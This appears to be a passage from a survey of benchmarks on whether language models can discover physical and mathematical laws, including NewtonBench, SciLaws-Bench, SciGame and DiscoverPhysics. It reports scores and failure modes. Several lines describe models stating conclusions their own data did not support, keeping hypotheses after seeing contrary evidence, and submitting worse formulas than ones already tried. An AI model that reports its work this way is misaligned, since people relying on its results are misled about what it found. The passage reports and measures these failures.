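Ganeshan expected language models to invent formulas for sequences without a recurrence. Claude did give a confident but wrong continuation for 2 of 17 such sequences, GPT-4o for 1 of 20 and Llama for 4 of 19, but the models mostly answered that they had found no formula (in 11, 19 and 17 cases respectively). Confident errors were more common on the sequences that did have a recurrence, where GPT-4o made 9 in 20. The sequences without a recurrence still have definitions, so they are only a rough substitute for random data.

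### Altered laws of physics

Researchers can make recall less useful by changing a known law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 physical laws to make 108 new ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, gravity is proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The model chooses masses and distances, and a simulator returns the force. Moving two masses from distance 1 to distance 4 divides the force by 8 under the altered law and by 16 under Newton's, so one comparison reveals the change. In harder versions, the law is part of a larger system, and the model might be given only an object's motion and have to infer the force from it.

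The score is the share of tasks on which the model finds the right form of the law, ignoring the values of constants. GPT-5 scored 75.9% overall in 2025, and 40.3% on the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Access to code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9% but slightly lowered that of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 47.8% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues found that capable models with code tended to stop exploring too early and refine a formula that was only roughly right.

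*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports NewtonBench scores for three newer models and compares a plain agent with one that keeps a record of its hypotheses. The second agent writes four candidates at a time, retests old hypotheses against each new result, and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer.

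| Model | All tasks, plain | All tasks, with record | Hardest tasks, with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |

These models are built for speed or small size, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The improvement from keeping a record is more informative, because both columns use the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the plain agent made claims that its own data didn't support in 25.1% of runs, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. Keeping a record reduced these figures to 19.8% and 9.5%. So a language model that can run experiments doesn't necessarily use them to test its hypotheses.

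Huang and colleagues tested larger models from 2026 on SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark they built from 118 research problems. For each problem, they added new structure to a published formula and let the model query a noisy simulation of the altered formula. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of cases. To measure recall, they asked 14 models to write the published formulas without seeing any data. On the 46 problems where none of the models could do this reliably, GPT-6 still recovered 39% of the altered laws, so its success didn't depend much on remembering the original.

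Being able to recall a law helped the 14 models recover its published form but not the structure added to it. They recovered at least the published form in 92% of attempts when every model could recall the law, and in 61% when none could. They found the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of attempts in both cases. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published form and none found the added structure.

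*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported much lower scores. It tested models on 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published after the models' training data ended. Given the results of four preset experiments, nine models found the exact formula for the unaltered classical laws in 58.6% of runs on average. Every model scored zero on altered versions of those laws, and the average on altered relations from the recent papers was 8.9%. GPT-6 Astra did best when it could choose its own experiments, with 16.7%.

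Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a law makes an altered version harder to learn. The scores of zero on altered classical laws and 8.9% on altered recent ones fit that explanation. But the scores may also have been low because four experiments provide very little data, and because altering a law can make it more complicated as well as less familiar. The high score on unaltered classical laws probably reflects recall, since four results would rarely be enough to work out an unknown law.

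### Good predictions from the wrong formula

An explicit formula can still be a local approximation, and models submitted such formulas in several of these benchmarks. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) ran GPT-4.1, an old model, on NewtonBench and had a separate program choose most of the measurements. On medium-difficulty tasks with access to code, this cut the average prediction error from 0.626 to 0.149, but the share of laws recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. Each ordinary condition had only 24 runs, so the small gain in recovered laws could be chance.

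*DiscoverPhysics* tests whether language models can both predict and explain motion in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The model places test particles, observes how they move, then submits a program that predicts their motion and a written explanation of the laws. To pass, it needs a program whose error is below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths and an explanation that another language model scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

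In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and adjust its constants instead of revising the idea behind it. An earlier Claude model judged the explanations and might have favoured Claude's, but it rated GPT-5.5 higher when both models had fewer rounds of experiments. Both models did worst on worlds with hidden structure. In one failed attempt, the model took measurements at too few points in time to detect that the force was changing.

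Models sometimes fail by submitting a worse formula than one they have already tried. SciLaws-Bench also has a version with real scientific data, where matching the best published formula scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Huang and colleagues scored every formula the models tried, and GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

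The method from Singhal and colleagues avoids this problem by using new examples to choose the program. This works well when every input has a definite right answer and the new examples are typical of the inputs that matter, but it is less reliable for scientific laws. In SciLaws-Bench, when two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one also met more of the scientific requirements in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half. The best-fitting formula that one model tried for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.
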